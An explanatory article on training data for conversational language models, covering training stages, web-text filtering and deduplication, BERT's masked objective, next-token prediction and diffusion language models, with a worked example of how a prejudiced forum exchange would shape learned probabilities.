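# Choosing training data for conversational language models: self-supervision, filtering, quality and safety

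## How a conversational model is trained and where its data is chosen

A conversational language model is a computer program that writes replies to what people type. Developers train it first on trillions of words of web pages, academic papers and computer code, then on a much smaller collection of conversations. They choose the text in each collection, and their choices affect what information the model can provide, how well it writes, and how it responds when somebody tells it something false or cruel.

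A *language model* assigns probabilities to text. Given a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words), it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks a likely token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, usually billions of them) to make the tokens that occur in real text more probable. The text that developers collect for training is called a *corpus*.

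The choice of corpus matters a good deal, at least for knowledge. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public model designs and corpora from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. Better corpora cut the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The experiment does not show whether that ratio holds for very large models, and multiple-choice tests do not measure how a model behaves in conversation.

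### From raw text to an assistant

A conversational model is trained in stages, each with its own text. The first stage, *pretraining*, is usually by far the largest. It produces a *base model*, which continues text fluently but does little else reliably. A base model given a question may answer it or may write more questions like it, because web pages contain lists of questions as well as answers. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes the same limitation in a base model called Evon-Base, which was fluent in its target languages but still had to learn to follow requests, finish answers, keep up a conversation and use the language the user asked for.

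*Mid-training* comes next. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture to improve particular skills such as mathematics, with adjustments to the model that shrink as the stage goes on. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term has no agreed definition and reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between two others, usually with more specialised text, some of which is often already in the form of instructions. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also includes the training that extends a model to long documents.

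*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specific dataset. Here the dataset consists of requests with suitable replies. In preference tuning, developers then give the model pairs of replies and train it towards the better one. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which the model writes its own replies and a program or a second model scores them.

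Two recent models are publicly documented in enough detail to give figures for all this. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model trained on AMD chips.

| Stage | Kind of text | Olmo 3 | Instella-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
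| Pretraining | Web pages, papers, code, mathematics | 5.9 trillion tokens | 7.1 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Selected code and mathematics, questions with answers, instructions, worked reasoning | 100 billion tokens | about 100 billion tokens |
| Long-document training | Scientific PDFs and other long texts, with some mathematics and code | 50 or 100 billion tokens, by model size | about 214 billion tokens |
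| Fine-tuning | Requests with replies | 2.15 million prompts | about 2.9 million examples |
| Preference tuning | Better and worse replies to the same request | 260,000 prompts | 150,000 pairs |

The last two Olmo 3 figures are for its Instruct version, which the team built for ordinary chat. Instella-MoE then went through reinforcement learning on 29,800 prompts.

Post-training uses far fewer tokens than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 45 billion post-training tokens for the Olmo 3 family, less than 1% of the pretraining total, and 37.5 billion for SmolLM3, a small open model pretrained on 8 trillion. The fine-tuning mix in *Rufus-Air* (2026) is similar in size, at 44.5 billion tokens. Mid-training varies much more. SmolLM3 used 3.2 trillion tokens for it, including long documents, which is equal to 40% of its pretraining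 total, while Olmo 3 used 100 billion, or under 2%.

A training stage that uses little data can still change a model's performance substantially. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Instella-MoE scored 70.9 after pretraining and 77.1 after mid-training, but training on long documents then lowered the score to 62.8. Liu and colleagues next trained the model on about 20 billion tokens rich in mathematics and code, under 0.3% of the pretraining amount. This raised the score to 81.5 but made results on long documents somewhat worse. The order of the training data therefore matters as well as the total amount, and improving one skill can weaken another.

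Most commercial developers publish far less than these two teams. The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a minimum form for it. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* also reports that some of the existing summaries took a lot of manual searching to find. The size bands on the form are broad. Maynard observes that the top band for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens", includes Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5 and the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. Held's *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives a range of 15 to 40 trillion tokens for recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Detailed knowledge of how developers choose text therefore comes mostly from open projects.

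### Six things a developer can do with text

*Curation* covers every choice about what a model trains on. A developer can collect text, remove some of it, label it, rewrite it, weight it so that the model trains on some kinds more often than others, and add text that the collection lacks. *Filtering*, the most common term, means only removing text, either by a fixed rule or by a score.

For the web portion of Olmo 3's training data, Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used simple rules to remove sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content, documents that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English, which left about 39 billion documents. Removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion. The final training mix drew on 3.15 billion of these, roughly one in eighty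 of the original documents.

The team removed PDFs that exposed personal information, as well as badly written ones. They found that looking for names and employers was not enough, since every conference paper contains both. Instead, they asked whether that type of document is meant for the public, as a conference paper is and a bank statement with the same name and employer is not.

Labelling attaches information to text. The Olmo 3 team sorted its web pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 bands by quality score, giving 480 bins. The team used these labels to weight the text. To choose the weights, it trained many very small models, each on a different mixture, fitted a formula that predicts test scores from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted scores. It also avoided repeating any kind of text more than about four to seven times. *Upsampling* means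 giving a kind of text a larger share than it would otherwise have. In the final mix, code appears at three times its original volume and mathematical web pages at more than four times, while only a little over half of the available web text was included.

Held describes a similar procedure for Marin, another open project, with 152 source datasets, 200 bins and just over 1,000 small trial runs. Held also says some low-scoring text is worth keeping because much of the text a model will process in use is messy. In both procedures, benchmark scores determine the weights. One of the Olmo 3 tests measures how well a model predicts real user chats, but most cover knowledge, mathematics and code, so a text that taught tact but no facts would probably get little weight.

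Rewriting goes further than selection because it can repair text. *DataOrchestra* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that rules cannot fix broken tables or bad grammar, while a language model can but may introduce factual errors. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) uses a language model to both select and rewrite. The model receives the raw code of a web page and a written description of useful training text, then either produces clean text or discards the page. From a fixed pool of pages, this method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM, a widely used filtered corpus, and models trained on its output predicted test text better.

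Developers deliberately add data mostly in the later stages of training. Ettinger and colleagues kept questions with answers and chat examples out of the main pretraining stage and added them in mid-training instead. They did this partly because too little of this material exists to matter among trillions of tokens, and partly because it affects test scores so strongly that it would make other sources hard to compare. In fine-tuning, nearly all the text is added deliberately. About 110,000 of the 2.15 million prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct, or one in twenty, come from three collections about safety.

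### Classifiers and their mistakes

Nobody can read billions of documents, so classifiers do much of the sorting. A *classifier* is a program that scores how likely each item is to belong to a category, such as good prose or abuse. It learns from examples. For the Olmo 3 quality classifier, the good examples included answers to questions and chats with assistants, and the bad ones were a sample of ordinary web text.

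A *threshold* is the score at which a developer acts, for instance by discarding everything below it. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using two thresholds on one corpus. The developers trained on 10 trillion tokens, then filtered the same corpus again at a much higher quality threshold and trained on what was left for another trillion tokens.

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are truly bad, and *recall* is the share of truly bad items that the filter flags. A filter with low precision throws away a lot of harmless text, while one with low recall leaves a lot of bad text in.

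Suppose a corpus of one million comments contains 10,000 abusive ones. A filter flags 12,000 comments, of which 8,000 are abusive. Its precision is 8,000/12,000, or 67%, and its recall is 8,000/10,000, or 80%. It removes 4,000 harmless comments and misses 2,000 abusive ones. If the developer raises the abuse score required for removal, the filter might flag 5,000 comments, of which 4,500 are abusive. Precision would rise to 90% and recall would fall to 45%. For a given classifier, improving one usually worsens the other, and which to favor depends on whether lost text or leftover abuse does more damage.

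Both figures depend on a judgement of which data is bad, and at scale often only another model can provide it. Liang trained a set of small, fast classifiers to imitate the large model that had judged the web pages, and they agreed with it on 94.6% of decisions to keep or discard. That percentage measures only agreement with the large model, so it would be just as high if the large model had judged the pages badly.

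### From Wikipedia to selected conversations

In 2018 developers trained encoders, models that read a passage as a whole and are not built to write, on books and Wikipedia. BERT, the best known, was trained on about 3 billion tokens. According to Held's lecture slides, *Data, Data, and Data*, it had no quality filter because its makers assumed that both sources were good. GPT-2 followed in 2019, trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise pages like those and kept the parts of Common Crawl that resembled them, about 400 billion tokens. Between 2019 and 2021 several groups trained chatbots on filtered social media threads, many of them from Reddit, using one person's post as the prompt and another's as the reply. Since then, developers have built assistants by general pretraining followed by training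 on selected conversations. LIMA used 1,000 hand-picked examples, Alpaca used 52,000 that an OpenAI model had generated, and current mixes contain millions.

### One exchange and three questions

Suppose a crawler picks up a short forum exchange in which Speaker A says, "My new neighbours are foreigners, so they must be thieves," and Speaker B replies, "I agree." Whether a developer should train on it depends on which of three questions the developer is asking.

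A model can learn from this text. If the word "thieves" is hidden, the rest of the passage offers clues to it, and the original text supplies the answer. A model would learn some grammar and the use of "so" before a conclusion, and it would also learn to associate foreigners with theft.

It is less clear whether the exchange is a good example of conversation. B's reply fits what A said, and real people do talk like this. But it would fit after almost any opinion, and it gives A nothing to respond to.

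A chatbot should not answer like B. B's two-word reply would be harmless after "It looks like rain," but here it agrees with something harmful. A classifier that scored the reply alone would have nothing to flag.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict both speakers' lines, but in fine-tuning, developers often train it only on the assistant's turns and supply the others as context. In the mix for *Rufus-Air*, the model learned to write 23.5 million of the 66.7 million turns. If the neighbours exchange slipped into such a mix with B as the assistant, the model would practise agreeing with A's accusation but not writing it.

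## How hiding words turns plain text into training examples

Machine learning has often depended on people to label examples, for instance by marking thousands of emails as spam or not spam. Nobody could do that for trillions of words. Language models don't need these labels because a program can hide a word in a sentence, have the model predict it, and compare the prediction with the word the writer used. Researchers call this *self-supervised learning* because the text itself supplies the correct answers.

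In 1953 Wilson Taylor proposed the cloze procedure, a fill-in-the-blank test of how readable a text is. Taylor deleted words from a passage, asked readers to fill the gaps and counted how many they got right, since readers can restore more of an easy passage than of a hard one. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2019) cites this test as the inspiration for *masked language modelling*, in which a model predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Devlin and colleagues used the guesses to grade the model instead of the passage, and then adjusted the model's parameters so that it would guess better.

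### BERT's training procedure

BERT is a *Transformer*, the network design behind nearly all current language models. A Transformer processes a passage in layers, and in each of BERT's layers every position can take in information from every other position. This lets the model use context on both sides of a word, but it also lets the model copy the word it has to predict if that word is visible. Suppose the word is "dog". In one layer, the next position takes in the information that the word before it is "dog". In the following layer, the position of "dog" can take that information back. Hiding the word prevents this copying.

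To train BERT, a program selects 15% of the tokens in each training sequence at random. In a sequence of 512 tokens, the longest that BERT accepts, that is about 77 tokens. The program replaces about 61 of them (80%) with a special mask token and about 8 (10%) with random tokens, and leaves the remaining 8 or so unchanged. For each of the 77 positions, BERT then computes a probability for each of the 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The other 435 tokens serve only as context.

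Training tries to reduce a number called the *loss*. Here it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the original token, added up over the selected positions:

loss = − Σ log p(xᵢ | x̃), for every selected position i

In this formula, xᵢ is the original token at position i, and x̃ is the whole sequence after the program has altered it. Devlin and colleagues use the example "my dog is hairy", with "hairy" as the selected word. If the model gives "hairy" a probability of 0.4, the loss for that word is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. The loss would be about 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and 4.61 at 0.01. An untrained model that spread its probability evenly over 30,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.3. The loss depends only on the probability of the original word, so when "hairy" gets 0.4, it doesn't matter whether the remaining 0.6 goes to "friendly" or to "apple".

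The program leaves some of the 77 positions unmasked because the mask token never appears in the text that BERT processes after pretraining. A model that had learned to do useful work only at masks would do badly on ordinary sentences. With the mixed procedure, any visible word may be wrong (the example becomes "my dog is apple") and the model may have to make a prediction at any position, so it has to work out from the context what belongs at each one. The unchanged words also bias the model towards the word actually present. Random replacements affect only 1.5% of all tokens, which Devlin and colleagues consider too few to harm what the model learns about language.

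The problem was real but small. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the mixed procedure scored 84.2 and masks alone scored 84.3. The mixture helped more when the researchers used BERT's internal representations, without fine-tuning, to find names of people and places in text. It scored 94.9 there, against 94.0 for masks alone.

### Next-sentence prediction

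The order of sentences in a document also provides a label that no one has to write by hand. Many tasks depend on how two pieces of text relate, such as whether a paragraph answers a question, and predicting single words does not directly train a model to recognize these relationships. Devlin and colleagues therefore paired two stretches of text in each training example. Half the time, the second stretch followed the first in the corpus; otherwise, it was picked at random from elsewhere. The model had to tell which. In one of their examples, a man goes to a store, and the next sentence is either that he bought a gallon of milk or that penguins are flightless.

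BERT got this right 97% to 98% of the time, which suggests the task was fairly easy, because a random stretch of text is usually about something else. Training on it still seemed to help. When the researchers left it out, accuracy at judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question fell from 88.4 to 84.9, while the MNLI score fell only from 84.4 to 83.9.

### BERT's data and results

Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT on BooksCorpus, a collection of books containing 800 million words, and on 2.5 billion words from English Wikipedia. They kept only Wikipedia's running text, dropping lists, tables and headers. They considered it critical to use whole documents rather than shuffled sentences, because the model needed long unbroken passages. Training went over the 3.3 billion words about 40 times and took four days on Google's specialised chips.

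Developers use human labels only after this, when they adapt BERT to a particular task by adding one output layer and fine-tuning the model on labelled examples. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU.

The researchers compared BERT with GPT, which OpenAI had published in 2018 and trained to predict text from left to right. For this comparison, they gave the smaller version of BERT the same number of parameters as GPT, 110 million. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, this smaller BERT averaged 79.6 and GPT 75.1. The largest gain came on the task with the fewest labelled examples, about 2,500, where BERT scored 66.4 and GPT 56.0. A larger BERT with 340 million parameters averaged 82.1.

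The equally sized BERT and GPT models differed in more than their training objectives. GPT was trained only on BooksCorpus, and BERT processed four times as many words in each training step, for the same number of steps. For a better-controlled comparison, Devlin and colleagues trained two models on the same data with the same settings. One predicted masked words, the other predicted text from left to right, and neither used next-sentence prediction.

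| Task | Masked | Left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| Does this sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| Do two news sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| Is this film review positive? (SST-2) | 92.6 | 92.1 |
| Mark the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD) | 87.9 | 77.8 |

The masked model scored higher on every task, by a large margin on MRPC and SQuAD and by two points or less on the other three. The reason for the SQuAD gap is fairly clear. The model must predict whether each word of the passage starts or ends the answer, and a left-to-right model has to do this without using the words that follow. Adding a component that read in both directions raised the left-to-right model's SQuAD score to 84.9 but lowered its MRPC score to 75.7.

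### Predicting the next token instead

Despite these results, chatbots descend mostly from GPT's approach. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, notes that modern language models by and large still generate text one token at a time. *Next-token prediction* rests on the fact that the probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, multiplied by that of the second token given the first, and so on to the end:

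p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The loss has the same form as BERT's, but it covers every position and uses only the text to the left:

loss = − Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), for every position i

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats next-word prediction as a special case of masking, in which everything to the right of each position is hidden. Information in the network flows only from left to right, so no position has access to the word it must predict, and the program does not have to remove any words from the input.

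Next-token prediction makes every token a target, so a 512-token sequence gives the model roughly 512 predictions to learn from, where BERT gets 77. The model can make all of these predictions in one pass because the real text is available during training. It can use the true preceding words to predict each token without first generating the earlier ones. Dieleman credits this parallel training with making the method extremely scalable. Because BERT had fewer targets, it took slightly longer than a left-to-right model to reach its best results in Devlin and colleagues' comparison, but its MNLI accuracy passed the other model's almost immediately.

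Next-token prediction has a more basic advantage for writing replies, because the task is the same in training and in use. When somebody sends a chatbot a message, the reply does not exist yet, so the model has to predict each token from the text before it. Suppose that after some message a model gives "I" a probability of 0.2 as the first word of the reply, and "agree" a probability of 0.5 after "I". The probability that the reply begins with "I agree" is then 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. The losses for the two words, 1.61 and 0.69, add up to 2.30, which is −ln 0.1. The reply is finished when the model predicts a token that marks the end.

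BERT's training always left about 85% of the passage in place, so it was never trained to write a passage from scratch. It also predicts each hidden word separately. If a program hides both words of a city's name, BERT may rate New York and Los Angeles as equally likely, and picking the best guess for each gap separately could produce "New Angeles". A next-token model predicts the second word after the first, so it can take the first into account. To generate a reply with BERT, someone must also set the number of gaps before it can fill them, without knowing how long a good reply will be.

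### How many words to hide

Encoders are still widely used to sort and search text, including as filters that detect abuse, so researchers still study how best to train them. BERT's rate of 15% became a convention because researchers believed that hiding more words would leave too little context. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) found in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* that hiding 40% worked better for models the size of the larger BERT. Even with 80% hidden, a model kept 95% of its performance after fine-tuning.

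They explain this by separating two effects of a higher rate. It removes context, which makes each prediction harder, but it also gives the model more predictions to learn from. At 40%, a 512-token sequence has about 205 targets and 307 visible tokens, compared with 77 and 435 at BERT's rate. Larger models did better with higher rates. The best rate was also higher when the program hid random single tokens than when it hid whole phrases, presumably because a missing phrase leaves fewer nearby clues.

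Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) tested masking rates from 20% to 50% in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* and found that the best rate depended on model size and task, though search tasks consistently favoured high rates. Their main question was whether encoders need masking at all, since some of the strongest recent ones had started out as next-token models. But those models were also much bigger than ordinary encoders and had trained on far more text, so their success could have come from scale alone.

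To separate the two, the researchers trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each base model on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text, in the same order. They then ran over 15,000 rounds of fine-tuning and testing, always with the context on both sides visible. Masked training was better overall, most clearly at classifying sentences and marking answers in a passage. Next-token training matched it at labelling individual words, and did much better at this in the 610-million-parameter models. Next-token models also learned faster at first. In sentence classification, they led for about the first 10,000 of 42,000 steps before the masked models caught up and often passed them.

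That pattern suggested using both methods in turn. With the total amount of training fixed, models that spent the first quarter on next-token prediction and the rest on masking reliably beat models that only did masking. The result was more surprising for developers choosing among finished models, because another 22,000 steps of masked training helped a next-token model more than one that had trained with masks from the start.

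Another 2025 experiment produced a conflicting result. As *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) summarises it, Weller and colleagues trained matched pairs of models on up to 1.7 trillion tokens, one model in each pair to predict masked tokens and the other to predict the next token, and then switched the objectives. Even after 50 billion more tokens, a converted model still lagged behind one trained on the same objective from the start. The relative length of the second phase may explain part of the disagreement. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' extra masked training used about 52 billion tokens, half as many as the original pretraining, whereas Weller and colleagues' 50 billion was about 3% of theirs. Nobody has tested that explanation directly. On present evidence, masked training still matters for an encoder, but pretraining need not begin with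 it.

### Chat models that fill in blanks

Since 2025, researchers have also built chatbots on the masked objective by turning it into a form of *diffusion*, a method that image generators made well known. A diffusion model learns to repair data with varying amounts of damage. To generate something new, it starts with pure noise and repairs it step by step. In a masked diffusion language model, the damage consists of mask tokens.

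The best-known early example at large scale is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. Its training differs from BERT's mainly in how much the program hides. For each sequence the program draws a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1, then masks each token with probability t. The loss is BERT's with a weight in front:

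loss = − (1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x̃), for every masked position i, averaged over many random draws

The weight makes up for the changing number of targets. With t at 0.1, a 512-token sequence has about 51 masked tokens, and each counts ten times. With t at 0.9, it has about 461, and each counts 1.1 times. In both cases the total is on the scale of the full 512 tokens. Unlike BERT's loss, this one is, on average, never smaller than the negative log probability of the whole text under the model, so reducing it raises a lower bound on the probability the model assigns to real text. LLaDA can write from scratch because it was trained on text with nearly every token hidden.

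To produce a reply, a program places a row of mask tokens after the user's message, and the model predicts all of them at once. The program keeps the model's most confident predictions, masks the others again, and repeats. More rounds usually give better text but take longer. For fine-tuning, Nie and colleagues used 4.5 million pairs of prompts and replies, and masked only words in the replies.

LLaDA trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. It beat LLaMA2 7B, a next-token model with a similar amount of training data, on nearly all of 15 standard tests, and was roughly level with LLaMA3 8B, which trained on 15 trillion. It scored 65.9 on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 65.4 for LLaMA3, but 49.8 on a set of hard reasoning problems, where LLaMA3 scored 57.6. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had estimated that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much computation as next-token prediction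 to assign equally high probability to text. They now argue that this measure is only indirectly related to how well a model performs tasks, and that diffusion optimises a bound on it. When they trained both kinds of model on the same data, scores on six tasks rose at similar rates as computation increased.

Later models narrowed the gap with the next-token models of their time. Each team chose its own tests for the averages in the table, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

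| Diffusion model | Score | Next-token model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLLaDA 8B, base | 63.9 | Qwen2.5 7B, base | 63.3 |
| iLLaDA 8B, chat | 67.1 | Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 77.1 |
| LLaDA2.0-flash, chat | 73.18 | Qwen3-30B, chat | 73.60 |
| LLaDA2.1-flash, chat (slower setting) | 73.54 | Qwen3-30B, chat | 73.09 |

iLLaDA comes from Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, who trained it from scratch on 12 trillion tokens. Its base version is level with Qwen2.5, but its chat version is ten points behind. The researchers attribute most of that gap to reinforcement learning, which Qwen2.5 had and iLLaDA did not. This is plausible, since the base models are so close, but they have yet to test it. They also changed how fine-tuning works. Their program masks words anywhere in a conversation, so the model learns to restore the user's lines as well as the assistant's.

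In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) saved computation on a much larger model by starting from a finished next-token model and training it to fill in blocks of masked text, one block after another. With a block of one token, this is ordinary next-token prediction. They increased the block size in stages to 4,096 tokens, trained at length at that size, and then reduced it to about 32, which makes generation faster. The resulting model has 100 billion parameters and an average score close to that of Qwen3-30B, which has 30 billion. A fairer comparison is with Ling-flash-2.0, a next-token chat model of the same family and size, which averaged 72.15 on the same tests.

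During fine-tuning, Bie and colleagues also addressed a long-standing weakness of masking, which is that only some tokens are targets. They made two copies of each conversation and masked in one copy exactly the reply tokens left visible in the other, so that every reply token was a target once. The method helped with small datasets but showed no advantage in pretraining beyond about 100 billion tokens.

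Filling many gaps at once brings back the "New Angeles" problem, and a model that never revises its words cannot fix the error. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an idea close to BERT's random replacements. Besides masking some tokens, it swaps others for random ones and trains the model to restore the originals, so the model can edit its own drafts. During generation, a gap is filled when the model gives a word a high enough probability, and an existing word is replaced when the model gives a different word a high enough probability. With a low threshold for filling gaps, LLaDA2.1 produces about 5.9 tokens per step and averages 72.34, while a higher threshold lowers the output to 3.6 tokens per step and raises the average to the 73.54 in the table.

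Training on random swaps only partly prepares a model to correct its own mistakes. Yao (2026) points out in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* that a random token usually looks out of place, while the model's own mistakes are fluent and confident, such as a wrong last digit after correct working. Yao had the model fill in the masked positions and then trained it to correct the result. Accuracy generally improved, and the model made fewer needless edits.

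Most recent diffusion language models work with masks, but Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma starts from up to 256 random tokens instead, according to *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026). At each step, the program keeps the predictions the model is confident in and replaces the others with new random tokens. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) traces both masking and random replacement back to BERT. DiffusionGemma came from Gemma 4, a next-token model. It writes about 1,479 tokens per second on one chip, nearly five times as many as Gemma 4 in its fastest mode. It is less accurate, scoring 73.2 to Gemma 4's 82.3 on a set of graduate-level science questions and 69.1 to 88.3 on competition mathematics, though the two are almost equal on the much easier GSM8K problems.

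Speed is also the commercial argument for diffusion. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* presents a diffusion model that companies use in search, voice and coding products. It compares the model's quality with that of cheaper models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, not their best ones.

Developers still have to choose their data when they change the training objective. Nie and colleagues filtered LLaDA's web text with hand-written rules and language models, much as developers of next-token models do. They also used small next-token models to decide how much of each kind of text to include.

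### What the free label contains

In all these methods, the label is the word the writer used at that position. The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to that word, so training works the same way whether or not the sentence is true, kind or worth imitating.

Models learn many facts this way because training pulls them towards the proportions in their corpus. Suppose that 100 passages have the same words around a gap, and that 70 of the writers filled it with one word and 30 with another. The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If it gave the more common word 0.9, the average would rise to 0.76. When most writers are right, as they are about the capital of France, the model therefore learns to give the true word the highest probability, but it also learns to favour a prejudice that most of them repeat.

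In the neighbours exchange, speaker A wrote that the new neighbours are foreigners, "so they must be thieves". If a program hides the last word and the model gives "thieves" a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.92, and training raises that probability slightly. Another model, trained on gentler text, might give "lonely" the highest probability and "thieves" only 0.05. Its loss would be 3.00, and training would change it more. If A had written "lonely", the program would have treated that word as the correct answer instead of "thieves".

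The same holds for Speaker B's reply. After "I", the correct next token is "agree" because that is what B wrote, and a model that predicted "disagree" would have a higher loss. Next-sentence prediction does not help either. It would label B's reply as the true continuation of A's remark, but it would have given a sharp rebuttal the same label if B had written one. If the program had taken an "I agree" from another thread, the label would have been "not next", even though the words are identical.

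The label matters more in fine-tuning, because the developer is showing the model how to behave. If B is the assistant, LLaDA's method would train the model only on B's words, as fine-tuning often does. iLLaDA's method would also train it to restore "thieves".

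## What "quality" means when web text is filtered

A language model can train on any text without human labels, because a program can hide a word and the text itself supplies the answer. This does not make selecting the text unnecessary. The program can hide a word in a cookie notice as easily as in an encyclopedia article, and the model will then learn to predict cookie notices. The absence of labels has no bearing on whether that model is useful.

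Devlin and colleagues selected BERT's training text, using only whole documents from books and Wikipedia and leaving out lists and tables. Developers of masked models still select their data. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish encoder, applies its own quality filter to web text that others had already filtered.

A more serious version of the argument is that a large enough model can train on bad text without harm, or even learn from it. Experiments from 2026 partly support this, but only for training runs far larger than today's.

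### From web pages to clean text

FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens, has one of the best-documented pipelines. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets* how they made it from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. To test each step, they trained 1.71-billion-parameter models that differed only in their data and compared them on eight benchmarks.

| Step | Tokens left |
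|---|---|
| Text extraction, adult-site blocklist, English only, basic rules | 36 trillion |
| Removal of near-duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Further rules | 15 trillion |
| Educational score of at least 3 out of 5 (a separate corpus, FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion |

The first step is to separate the text of a page from its menus, adverts and code. Common Crawl offers a ready-made text version, which many older corpora used, but it retains many of the menus. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference with models of 1.4 billion parameters. On an average of 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, the model trained on the ready-made text scored 20.7, while models trained on text from two tools that work from the raw page scored 24.1 and 24.5.

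Next, a small classifier estimates which language a page is in. FineWeb kept pages that scored at least 0.65 for English.

Rules then remove text based on its visible form. C4, an older corpus, dropped every line that did not end in punctuation, and every page that contained a curly bracket (a sign of computer code) or a word from a blocklist. The blocklist also removes text in some dialects. The punctuation rule improved one benchmark more than any other rule did, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. To find rules that remove less text, Penedo and colleagues computed over 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of the same snapshot and looked for values that were common only in the worse one. They tried 16 rules and kept three, which remove a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its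 lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together these rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. They remove menus and product lists, but would also remove a poem or a chat log made of short messages.

### Finding near-duplicates

Exact copies of a page are easy to find, but many copies differ slightly, for instance in a date or an advert. Take two notices:

- Our shop opens at nine every day
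- Our shop opens at ten every day

Each contains six pairs of neighbouring words. Four pairs occur in both ("our shop", "shop opens", "opens at", "every day"), and the two notices contain eight different pairs between them. Their *Jaccard similarity* is the number of shared pieces divided by the number of different pieces in total:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 4/8 = 0.5

A billion pages would require about 500 million billion such comparisons, so developers use a shortcut called *MinHash*. A hash function turns each word pair into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same pair. For each notice, the program keeps only the smallest number. Each of the eight pairs is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the two notices have the same minimum only if they share that pair, as they do four of the eight. The chance of a match is therefore 4/8, which is the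 Jaccard similarity. With 112 different hash functions, the notices would match on about 56.

Penedo and colleagues used 112 functions in 14 groups of eight, and treated two pages as duplicates if all eight minimums agreed in at least one group. For pages with similarity s, the chance of this is:

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Two pages with a similarity of 0.5 have about a 5% chance of falling in the same group. The chance is 77% at a similarity of 0.75 and almost 100% at 0.9. The program can therefore sort pages by group and compare only those in the same group.

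The length of the pieces also matters. FineWeb's pipeline uses runs of five words, and the two shop notices share none of these runs. In a page of 1,000 words, however, changing one word in the middle affects only five runs, so the similarity stays at about 0.99.

Removing more duplicates does not always help. Penedo and colleagues first removed them across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest, which deleted up to 90% of the oldest ones. The resulting models were hardly better than models trained with the duplicates left in. In one snapshot from 2013, the tenth that remained was worse than the text that had been deleted, with more adverts and more incoherent lists of keywords. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot worked better.

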